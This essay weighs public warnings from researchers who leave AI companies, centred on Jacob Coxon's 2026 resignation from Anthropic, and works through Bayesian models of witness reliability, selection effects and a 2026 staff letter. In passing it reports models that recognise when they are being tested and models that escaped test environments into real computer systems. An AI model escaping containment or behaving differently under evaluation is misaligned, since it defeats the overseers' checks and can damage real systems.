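# How to weigh public warnings from people who leave AI companies

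## Who has left AI companies with warnings, and what they claimed

An insider warning is a public statement of alarm by someone who works or worked at an AI company, based partly on what that person saw there. Engineers, close colleagues of a company co-founder, and a Nobel laureate have issued them, usually on leaving or soon after. Most of the warnings say that the companies are building something dangerous faster than anyone can make it safe. People outside the companies cannot inspect unreleased systems or sit in on meetings, so they have to decide how far to trust the insider. Critics often dispute both the insider's claims and the motives for making them.

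### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text. This work makes models more capable and is different from safety research.

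"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in the first post, which *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reproduces. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Self-improving superintelligence would be AI that is far more capable than any human and does the research to produce its own successors. Further posts, reproduced in *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. Coxon also wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private.

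Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but race anyway because they trust no rival to act as responsibly as they would. He also told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

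The day after resigning, he gave the interview behind Axios' *Scoop*, which is more informative about his position than his posts. He left Anthropic after four months without any shares, because employees there must stay six months before their shares vest. He still holds shares in OpenAI. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

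Other accounts give a shorter time at Anthropic. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, and Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, gives a range of six weeks to four months. On any of these figures, he spent roughly nine-tenths of his three years or more at the two companies at OpenAI, so his claims about Anthropic are based on a short time there.

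Several Anthropic employees responded to Coxon's resignation publicly and under their own names, though staff usually stay silent about resignations of this sort. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he also believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior people worry more. Lichtenberg (2026),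 in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Hubinger's 10% covers the ten years to 2036, while Coxon was writing about the end of the 2020s, so it is not a probability for Coxon's date. It is also Hubinger's personal estimate, not the company's forecast, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. The article also says that plenty of serious researchers would put the figure far lower.

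Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks the press told the story backwards and that Coxon brought his fears to the companies rather than acquiring them there. In 2021, before he had worked on a leading language model, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". Goertzel does allow that Coxon's alarm seems heartfelt. Coxon has told TIME that he now hopes to do work similar to that of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The Wall Street Journal ran its interview 18 minutes before the first post. Sceptics took the timing as a sign of coordination, while paddo takes it as an ordinary press embargo.

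### Earlier exits

Coxon had many predecessors, Anthropic's own founders among them. They left OpenAI in 2021 over its approach to safety, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, point out. The better-known exits since then are these:

- July 2022: Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said publicly that its chatbot system LaMDA was sentient.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI.
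- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left amid disputes over safety, though his farewell message contained no warning.
- May 2024: Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, left and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
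- January 2025: Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI late in 2024, said publicly that the pace of AI development frightened him.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter that PC Gamer reported under the label "vaguepost".
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon left Anthropic.

Several of these people were more senior than Coxon, and Lichtenberg finds little in his argument that they had not already said. But Coxon's post reached a far larger audience, with more than 100 million views within days, against about 6 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year. The summer had also brought news that was easy to picture. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within roughly a week of each other,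 that models had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow development. None of this makes Coxon's claims truer than Leike's. Lichtenberg borrows the term "availability cascade" from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim gains plausibility because people keep hearing it, and this can happen with a true warning as readily as with a false one.

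### Four kinds of claim

A single resignation statement can mix claims that need different kinds of evidence. It may report an event or a breach, such as a skipped test, or judge what a company puts first. It may also report what colleagues believe or forecast what the technology will do. Coxon's statements in the posts and interviews fall into these categories as follows.

| Kind of claim | Coxon's statements | What would bear on it |
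|---|---|---|
| Event or breach | Models now know when they are being tested; he saw no compromise of safety at Anthropic | Test records, documents, other witnesses |
| Judgement of priorities | Neither company acts responsibly; OpenAI's staff have not absorbed the stakes; Anthropic's are caught in a race | The companies' conduct, and agreement on what responsible conduct would be |
| Colleagues' beliefs | Builders think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade; executives voice fear in private | The colleagues' own statements, surveys |
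| Forecast | Systems will soon be able to hack anything; control could slip by the end of 2027 | Trends in capability, and in the end the passage of time |

The claims in the top row are the least specific. Coxon's posts, which drew wide attention, allege no particular breach. In the interview, he described models' awareness of being tested as an everyday part of the work, and he pointed to the recent hacking incidents, which the companies had already disclosed. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders dismissing a danger. That is a fair complaint about evidence of wrongdoing, but it has less force against Coxon's stated fear, which is that Anthropic will cut corners in the future.

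Coxon's judgement that neither company acts responsibly depends on a standard of responsibility, so two people with the same facts could disagree about it. The Next Web reads him as saying that the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, not that it was fake, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. His colleagues did not plainly endorse this part. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best seems at odds with the word "gambling", although a person could believe both if the company is doing its best in a race it shouldn't be running. Amodei's agreement was also limited. paddo contrasts Coxon's sixth post, which suggests "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", with an essay in which Amodei argued for pacing development without halting it.

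Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, because he worked among them. The replies from Hubinger and Marks are direct evidence too, since both were describing their own beliefs. Critics say AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours the incumbents. That suspicion is more plausible for a corporate statement than for an employee who writes that his company has no plan. An outsider can therefore accept that some senior builders of AI seriously fear extinction. How many do is less clear, since "the people building AI" could mean a handful or nearly all of them. The fear was also already public. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about humans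 losing control of advanced AI. Readers who knew of that survey learned less from Coxon than others did.

Whether the colleagues are right is a separate question about forecasts. The editors at Axios found the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Both remarks seem right, but they apply to different forecasts. Seeing the next model early helps a researcher predict what AI will be able to do in a year. It helps much less in predicting how a superintelligence would behave, because nobody at any company has worked with one.

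Some sentences fit more than one row. "Racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" contains a forecast that the present path leads there and a judgement that the companies are hurrying along it. The thread's idea of a temporary ban and its appeal to researchers to "call for different conditions" are recommendations rather than claims. A reader might reject them while believing every factual statement around them, or accept them for reasons unrelated to Coxon.

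### Resigning in public and blowing the whistle

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, and she asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He fits the everyday meaning of the word, but the legal meaning is narrower. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report suspected law-breaking, or a danger the law specifies, to a recipient the law recognises, such as a regulator. Coxon's posts were public and accused nobody of breaking a law. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News whom Forlini quotes, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he revealed no non-public information about its practices.

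A whistleblower's report usually contains a claim that an investigator can check, and over many reports one can count how often such claims hold up. A resignation statement like Coxon's leaves the public mostly with the speaker's judgement and whatever his colleagues choose to confirm. The same person can do both, and Forlini sees some use in the vaguer kind of warning, because it may make it easier for other employees to speak if they don't have to prove what they say.

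### Warnings as evidence

Probability theory has a few terms for how much a piece of evidence should change a person's mind, and a simple example can introduce them. A diner is considering a restaurant, and a friend who used to cook there tells her not to go.

Before the friend spoke, she would have said that one in ten restaurants of that sort has a dirty kitchen. That 10% is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before considering the evidence. If six in ten former cooks would give such a warning when the kitchen was dirty, and two in ten would do so even when it was clean, because they resented the owner or the pay, then the warning is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This ratio of three is called the likelihood ratio. Among a hundred such restaurants, each with one former cook, the ten dirty kitchens would produce six warnings and the ninety clean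 ones would produce eighteen. Six of the twenty-four warnings would be true, so her new probability, the posterior, is 25%.

The friend's complaint raises the probability that the kitchen is dirty from 10% to about 25%, so the kitchen is still probably clean. If cooks from clean kitchens complained just as often as cooks from dirty ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the diner should stay at 10%, however sincere her friend is.

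How much a statement like Coxon's should change an outsider's views depends on the claim. Someone who doubted that senior people at Anthropic privately fear extinction should become much more confident that they do, since Hubinger and Marks would have been unlikely to write what they did if it were false. It is much harder to judge from the statement whether AI will escape human control, because the outsider has to estimate how likely a researcher with Coxon's history and convictions would have been to write the same seven posts if the danger were small.

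## How a report from an imperfect source should change a probability

In the restaurant example, we could choose how often former cooks warn people off dirty kitchens and clean ones, but for a real speaker we have to estimate those two rates. Philosophers and psychologists use a standard model for this, with two numbers besides the prior: the chance that the speaker's statement depends on the facts at all and, if it doesn't, the chance that the speaker would raise the alarm anyway.

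### A source that either tracks the truth or does not

Bovens and Hartmann set out the model for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and applied it to witnesses in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). The hearer does not know which of two kinds of source she has. With probability r the source is perfectly reliable, meaning it warns if the claim is true and stays silent if it is false. Otherwise the source is a randomiser, which warns with probability a whether or not the claim is true. A former employee who would have written the same angry letter about any employer counts as a randomiser, because the letter carries no information about this employer.

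If the claim is true, a reliable source is certain to sound the alarm and a randomiser does so with probability a. The alarm then has a probability of r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only a randomiser sounds it, and the probability is (1 − r)a. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

Suppose the prior is 10%, and r and a are both 0.5. Imagine 200 such claims, each with its own source. Twenty are true, and their sources raise 15 alarms, 10 from reliable sources and 5 from randomisers. The other 180 are false, and their sources raise 45 alarms, all from randomisers. So 15 of the 60 alarms are true, and the posterior is 25%. The likelihood ratio is 3, as it was for the restaurant.

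The table gives the results for this source and three others, all starting from a prior of 10%. A reassurance is a report that the claim is false.

| r | a | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Claim after an alarm | Claim after a reassurance | Chance that the source is reliable, after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 25% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 13% | 5% | 3% |
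| 0.5 | 0.05 | 21 | 70% | 5% | 67% |

### What a bias towards alarm does

Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 means that a source sounds the alarm 90% of the time, rather than half the time, when it isn't tracking the truth, yet the posterior only drops from 25% to 19%. Rewriting the ratio as 1 + r / ((1 − r)a) shows why. The second term is positive whenever r is above zero, so bias can lower the ratio towards 1 but never below it. And since a cannot exceed 1, bias alone cannot lower the ratio below 1 / (1 − r). With r at 0.5, a source that always sounds the alarm when it isn't tracking the truth still has a ratio of 2.

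Money, a grievance or hopes for the next job may raise *a* for a particular leaver, but showing this does not make the warning worthless. To do that, a critic has to lower *r* by arguing that the person would have said the same thing whatever he had seen. Goertzel makes this kind of argument when he claims that Coxon already had his fears before he joined the companies. If he is right, this weakens the warning more than any suspicion about publicity does.

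The same bias makes a reassurance from that source stronger evidence. A randomiser with a at 0.9 rarely says that all is well, so a source that does say so is probably reliable. The probability of the claim then falls from 10% to 1%, compared with 4% for the even-handed source. As a small example, a reader who thinks Coxon is prone to alarm has more reason to believe his remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

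McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, works through a case with a stronger motive to lie. A woman must announce the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Her brother holds ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her if she doesn't name it. She has scruples about lying and may face legal trouble if she does. On McGrew's assumed numbers, there is about a 75% chance, before she speaks, that she will tell the truth. If she names her brother's ticket, the chance that she spoke truly drops to 8%. But the probability that ticket 1 won rises from 1% to 8%, so even testimony given under threat makes its content about eight times as probable. If she names ticket 2 instead, against her own interest, the probability that ticket 2 won rises from 1% to 83%.

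### Why an improbable alarm costs its source some trust

An alarm about an unlikely claim should also lower the hearer's confidence that the source is reliable, as the last column of the table shows. In the first case, her confidence should fall from 50% to 17%, because only ten of the sixty alarms counted above came from reliable sources. Reliable sources seldom sound the alarm about a claim that is seldom true, while randomisers do so half the time.

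An alarm can lower trust in the speaker and still raise belief in the claim. After the alarm, there is a one-in-six chance that the source is reliable, which would make the claim certain, and a five-in-six chance that the source is a randomiser, which would leave the claim's probability at its old 10%. Adding one-sixth to five-sixths of 10% gives a new probability of 25%.

In this model, an alarm lowers trust in its source if the claim's prior is below a, the rate at which a randomiser would sound the alarm, and raises trust if the prior is above a. The fourth source in the table gains so much trust because it raises the alarm only one time in twenty when it is not tracking the truth, so even a claim with a 10% prior raises trust from 50% to 67%. People similarly take a colleague's single complaint seriously if that colleague is known for never making a fuss.

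McGrew adds that a claim lowers trust in a witness when it is improbable compared with the alternatives, not merely improbable in itself. Every report of a winning lottery number is improbable, but nobody trusts a newspaper less for printing one. If a witness with a 75% chance of speaking truly names ticket 1 as the winner of a fair lottery of 100 tickets, the probability that ticket 1 won rises from 1% to 75%. Trust in the witness stays the same, because any other number would have been just as unlikely. McGrew's example of a claim that does lower trust is that a neighbour is out walking an elephant named Daisy, when a collie named Daisy would be much more likely. An insider's report that a test was skipped on a particular Tuesday is no less believable for naming the day. A forecast that humans will lose control of AI by the end of next year is more like the elephant claim, at least for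 readers who think other outcomes are much more likely.

The philosopher Robert Fogelin, whom McGrew criticises, went further and argued that the improbability of an extreme claim, not its source, determines whether to believe it. His example was an imaginary man, Henry, whose stories of meeting celebrities multiply until listeners stop believing any of them. People reason similarly when they dismiss warnings of extinction as too wild to discuss. McGrew replies that a report can make its speaker less credible and still make its own content more probable. The probability of an extreme claim may well still be tiny after the report, but that's because it started tiny, and it doesn't justify ignoring the report.

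### When a warning counts against its own claim

A warning makes its claim less probable only if people in the speaker's position are more likely to give it when the claim is false than when it is true. Ignorance and bias do not produce this pattern. A speaker can consistently say the opposite of the truth only if they know the truth or if something else makes their warnings coincide with false claims.

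A public accusation can be evidence against a breach if employees with proof tend to report it privately. Suppose that employees who find proof of a serious breach mostly take it to a regulator in confidence, while disgruntled employees without proof mostly go to the press. If two in ten employees speak publicly when there is a breach and three in ten when there is none, the likelihood ratio is two-thirds, and a public accusation lowers the probability of a breach from 10% to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who says that a resignation made them more confident in a company needs an explanation of roughly this kind, and disliking the person who resigned isn't one.

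Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere built a rival model that allows for such sources. It replaces Bovens and Hartmann's two kinds of source with a range that runs from perfectly reliable through random to "anti-reliable". A hearer should believe the opposite of what an anti-reliable source says. The stock example is a used-car dealer who praises one car over another.

### How people treat doubtful sources

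Experiments suggest that people follow much of this reasoning, but that they are too quick to treat speakers as anti-reliable. For *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues asked 99 people, recruited largely through Lund University, to rate how convincing short claims on six topics were, from 0 to 10. The participants rated each claim again after learning who had made it. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Some participants were told that it came from Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, and others that it came from Michael, a drug addict.

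Reliable sources raised the ratings by an average of 1.8 points, and unreliable sources lowered them by 0.7. In a repeat with 79 people from an online job site, the changes were 2.2 up and 1.7 down. On Bovens and Hartmann's model, unreliable sources should at worst have had no effect, so some of the drop looks like a mistake. An addict who would recommend valium for anything gives no evidence for or against using it to treat coughs. The scale may exaggerate the mistake, because participants rated how "convincing" the claim was, and a claim can sound less convincing from an unreliable source without the listener thinking it more likely to be false.

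Collins and colleagues also tested whether a claim changes people's opinion of the person who makes it. Among 131 participants, an expected claim raised the speaker's reliability rating by 0.45 points and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.1. The repeat, again with 79 people, confirmed the rise but left the fall in doubt, at 0.2 points with a margin of error that included zero. In a final experiment, 416 people judged a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks, without any mention of reliability. They found the claim 0.64 points more convincing if the same speaker had earlier said something expected rather than something surprising.

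In the study closest to an insider warning, *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) told 100 people that a stock market crash had historically occurred in 5% of six-month periods. But on average, participants put the chance of a crash in the next six months at 32%, and the reliability of economists at 60%. They then read that an economist was "completely certain" of a crash. Belief in the crash went up and trust in the economist went down, as the model predicts. The evidence for both changes was strong. The trust ratings were about 10,900 times as probable if trust had changed as if it had not, and for belief the ratio was nearly two million. When two more economists agreed with the first, trust in the first one recovered.

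That is good evidence that people move in the right directions, but weaker evidence that they move by the right amounts, which Madsen and colleagues did not set out to test. The right amount depends heavily on where a participant starts. With a at 0.5, somebody who begins at 32% and trusts economists at 60% should end at 65%. Somebody with the same trust who took the 5% figure at face value should end at 17%. Most of the difference between a calm reader and an alarmed one would then come from their priors rather than from how they treated the economist.

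### Whether to trust a stranger

Most people who read a resignation thread know nothing about the speaker, so they still need a way to choose r. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two strategies. One is to assume that strangers are moderately reliable, say right 66% of the time, because people would hardly bother to talk to each other if they were no better than chance. With a 10% prior, a warning from such a stranger raises the probability to about 18%. The other is to judge the speaker by how plausible the claim sounds, as the participants in the experiments did.

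Judging a source by the plausibility of its claims can lead two reasonable people to trust it differently. Suppose two readers both set r and a at 0.5 for Coxon, but one initially gives his claim a 10% probability and the other gives it 60%. After his warning, the first reader's probability rises to 25%, while their trust in him falls from 50% to 17%. The second reader's probability rises to 82%, and their trust in him rises slightly, to 55%. Neither has made an arithmetic error, but they will now give different weight to his next claim, even on a subject they used to agree about. Collins and colleagues think this contributes to political polarisation, since it can happen without proof that anyone was wrong.

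Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over what makes it reasonable to believe what others say, and whether a hearer first needs a reason to trust the speaker. Hardly anyone in the debate doubts that people learn from what others tell them. David Hume thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*).

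According to reductionism, a view that descends from Hume, testimony is just another kind of evidence, and the hearer needs grounds for relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives three conditions: the hearer must have positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony is reliable, those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony, and she must have no unrebutted evidence that the testimony is false. Elizabeth Fricker's "Against Gullibility" (1994) defends a more modest version, in which the hearer must assess the particular speaker's honesty and competence but need not prove that testimony in general can be trusted.

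Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, held that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe one another, and that they are right to believe what they are told unless there is reason to doubt it. C. A. J. Coady revived this position in a 1992 book. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady argued that no one can justify relying on testimony without using some testimony. He concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, much like perception or memory.

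Coxon's case supports Coady's point. A reader who wants to check him can learn that he worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Hubinger and Marks backed much of what he wrote, but only from journalists and online posts. If her reasons may not rest on testimony, she has almost none, and would have to suspend judgement about most of the news. Fricker's version is easier to follow in practice, because the reader may take the reports of his employment for granted and ask whether he is sincere and in a position to know.

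Trust by default does not oblige her to believe the warning either. Reid's presumption gives way to contrary evidence, and here there is plenty, including the view of other researchers that the danger is far smaller. So once a speaker's record is well known, the two camps rely on much the same facts. They differ most over speakers whose record is unknown. r can roughly express this difference, although the philosophers are arguing about when a belief is justified, not about probabilities. With a at 0.5 and a prior of 10%, a wary hearer who starts r at 0.1 moves to 12% after an alarm, while a trusting hearer who starts r at 0.9 moves to 68%.

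The trusting figure looks much too high for a forecast about superintelligence. It is more reasonable for something the speaker has witnessed, such as how often models notice that they are being tested. Coady's comparison of testimony with perception and memory suggests why. A hearer relies on what a witness saw, but a forecaster has not seen the future, so the hearer has to rely on his judgement, and the case for accepting that without question is much weaker.

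### Where the model is too simple

McGrew mainly objects that almost no real source fits either of Bovens and Hartmann's two kinds. Almost no witness is perfect, and an imperfect witness is rarely random, since someone with a poor memory who is trying to be truthful still says things somewhat related to what happened. Under their model, a reliable source never errs, so a single proven mistake shows that the source is a randomiser and reduces r to zero. A researcher who wrongly predicted what one AI model would be able to do would therefore lose all credibility on every related subject. McGrew instead uses the probability that a witness speaks truly on a given occasion, which can rise or fall with the witness's record.

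The number r also combines competence and honesty. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, used a model that treats expertise and trustworthiness separately, and found in two experiments that people's ratings of claims backed by an expert were broadly consistent with it. Separating the two is useful because they answer different objections. Three years of training language models give Coxon expertise on how quickly the models improve, but less on how governments would respond to a dangerous system, and sincerity doesn't make up for that.

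A source also often reports something one step removed from what the hearer wants to know. Bovens and Hartmann's full model covers this case. Let p be the probability of the reported fact if the hearer's hypothesis is true, and q its probability if the hypothesis is false. Even a perfect source then has a likelihood ratio of only p/q. Suppose a reader wants to know whether AI will escape human control, and Coxon reports that his colleagues fear it. Suppose, for illustration, that they would be 90% likely to fear it if it were going to happen and 60% likely if it were not. A perfectly reliable report of their fear would raise a prior of 10% to 14%. With r and a at 0.5, the same report would raise it to 12%. On these figures, removing every doubt about Coxon's accuracy would raise the resulting probability by about two percentage points.

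The model also assumes that whether the claim is true doesn't affect whether the source is reliable. This is reasonable for a thermometer but doubtful for a person making a claim about their own workplace. If a company does punish employees for speaking openly, the best-informed ones may keep quiet, leaving people who know less to speak.

The source in the model always reports one way or the other, but most people who leave an AI company say nothing in public, and their silence shouldn't be treated as the reassuring report in the table. An employee may leave quietly because she saw nothing wrong, because she signed a contract that limits what she can say, or because she didn't want the attention. To draw a conclusion from silence, an outsider would have to know how many people with Coxon's fears leave without voicing them publicly.

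## Who leaves, who stays, and how to count several warnings

Some people who leave AI companies would warn the public even if nothing were wrong there. Others see something alarming and keep quiet. So a count of warnings means little until we compare it with the number we should have expected.

### How many warnings to expect

Suppose 300 people leave the leading AI companies each year. Fifteen of them (5%) already thought AI was extremely dangerous before they took the job, and a fifth of those go public after leaving. That makes three warnings a year even if nothing is wrong. Now suppose something is wrong, and it doubles the share of alarmed leavers to 10%. If a fifth of them still go public, we should expect six warnings a year.

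The actual number of warnings will vary around these averages. The Poisson distribution describes this variation when many people each have a small, independent chance of giving a warning. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k warnings is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

| Warnings in a year | Chance if nothing is wrong | Chance if something is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability that something is wrong, from a prior of 10% |
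|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.4% | 8.9% | 0.4 | 4% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 16.1% | 3.2 | 26% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 12.7 | 59% |

On these numbers, three alarming resignations in a year should leave us less worried than before. Six should worry us moderately, and eight should worry us a lot.

For these two averages, the ratio simplifies to 2^k × e^(−3). Each warning doubles the odds that something is wrong, and the silence of everyone else who left multiplies the odds by e^(−3), or about 0.05. With three warnings, the odds are multiplied by 8 × 0.05, or about 0.4, whereas someone who counted only the warnings would multiply them by 8.

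Outsiders could estimate the number of leavers from LinkedIn profiles. But nobody has measured how many recruits are alarmed before they start, how many alarmed leavers go public, or how far either share rises when something is wrong. The answer depends heavily on these numbers. If 10% of leavers were alarmed from the start, and trouble at the companies doubled that to 20%, the average number of warnings would be six without trouble and twelve with it. Six warnings would then have a ratio of 0.16, which makes them evidence against trouble. A reader who thinks the two starting shares are equally likely gets a ratio of about 0.9, which makes six warnings almost worthless as evidence.

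We also can't put the eight well-known exits, from Blake Lemoine's in 2022 to Jacob Coxon's in 2026, into the table. They are well known because journalists covered them, and at least one of the eight people, Ilya Sutskever, gave no warning when he left.

### Selection in both directions

A company that talks about the dangers of AI attracts people who worry about them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so Anthropic is an obvious employer for someone who already thinks AI could kill everyone. We should therefore expect more warnings from people who leave such a company, even if nothing is wrong there.

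*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how far self-selection can move a group's opinions. Before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI improved a lot between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. A safety team that recruits worried people has a similar bias, although its members know far more about AI than a public audience does.

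Selection also works in the other direction, because alarmed people leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members and customers can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, which deprives the organisation of its best critics.

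Suppose eight members of a team of twenty are alarmed and four of the eight resign. The alarmed share of the team drops from 40% to 25%, though nobody has changed their mind. A survey of the remaining staff would suggest that worry was fading.

Hirschman also saw a reason for alarmed people to stay. A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns over a bad foreign policy still has to live with its effects. Officials who opposed the Vietnam War could tell themselves that the worse things got, the more the administration needed them. An AI researcher who fears extinction is in much the same position, since the danger would reach her wherever she worked. This is one reason not to assume that people who stay are unworried. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and still works at Anthropic.

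People with a lot to lose by speaking may also keep quiet, because they fear for their shares or have signed an exit agreement, so silence is reassuring only to the extent that leavers were free to speak. Suppose this silences half of the leavers who would otherwise have gone public. The averages in the example drop from 3 and 6 to 1.5 and 3, and the silence of the other leavers multiplies the odds by 0.22 instead of 0.05. Three warnings then have a ratio of 1.8, so they point towards trouble, whereas in the original example they pointed away from it.

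People who stay and say nothing reveal even less. They may disagree with the warnings, agree but hope to help from inside, or like the work and the pay. Readers can learn more from what stayers say when somebody gives them an easy way to speak.

### The July 2026 staff letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a three-paragraph statement. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They also wrote that society may need to buy time, but that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

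News reports give different numbers of signatures because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, recorded 1,134 on the first day, the same number given in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the count above 1,200. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 on 2 August, which is consistent with the "more than 1,300" in a congressman's statement two days later, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). So "over 1,100" and "over 1,300" were both correct when written, and 1,324 is the best exact figure for early August.

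On the first day, 867 people signed the open letter by name and 267 anonymously. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared slightly later totals with headcounts from LinkedIn. By that measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the list includes people from other parts of Google.

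The letter has far more names behind it than any resignation, but it makes much milder claims. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet and gave no probability of disaster. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks its ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the result "softpedaling".

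The signatories' comments show that the letter's wording covers a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that there should be a plan for it. Each counts as one signature, so the letter's 1,324 signatures do not mean that 1,324 people agree with Coxon.

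Signing was also fairly safe, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed and both companies endorsed the letter. A signature against an employer's wishes would be stronger evidence of conviction. A thousand signatures also had a precedent in this industry. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an earlier letter urging their companies to resist US military pressure over the uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

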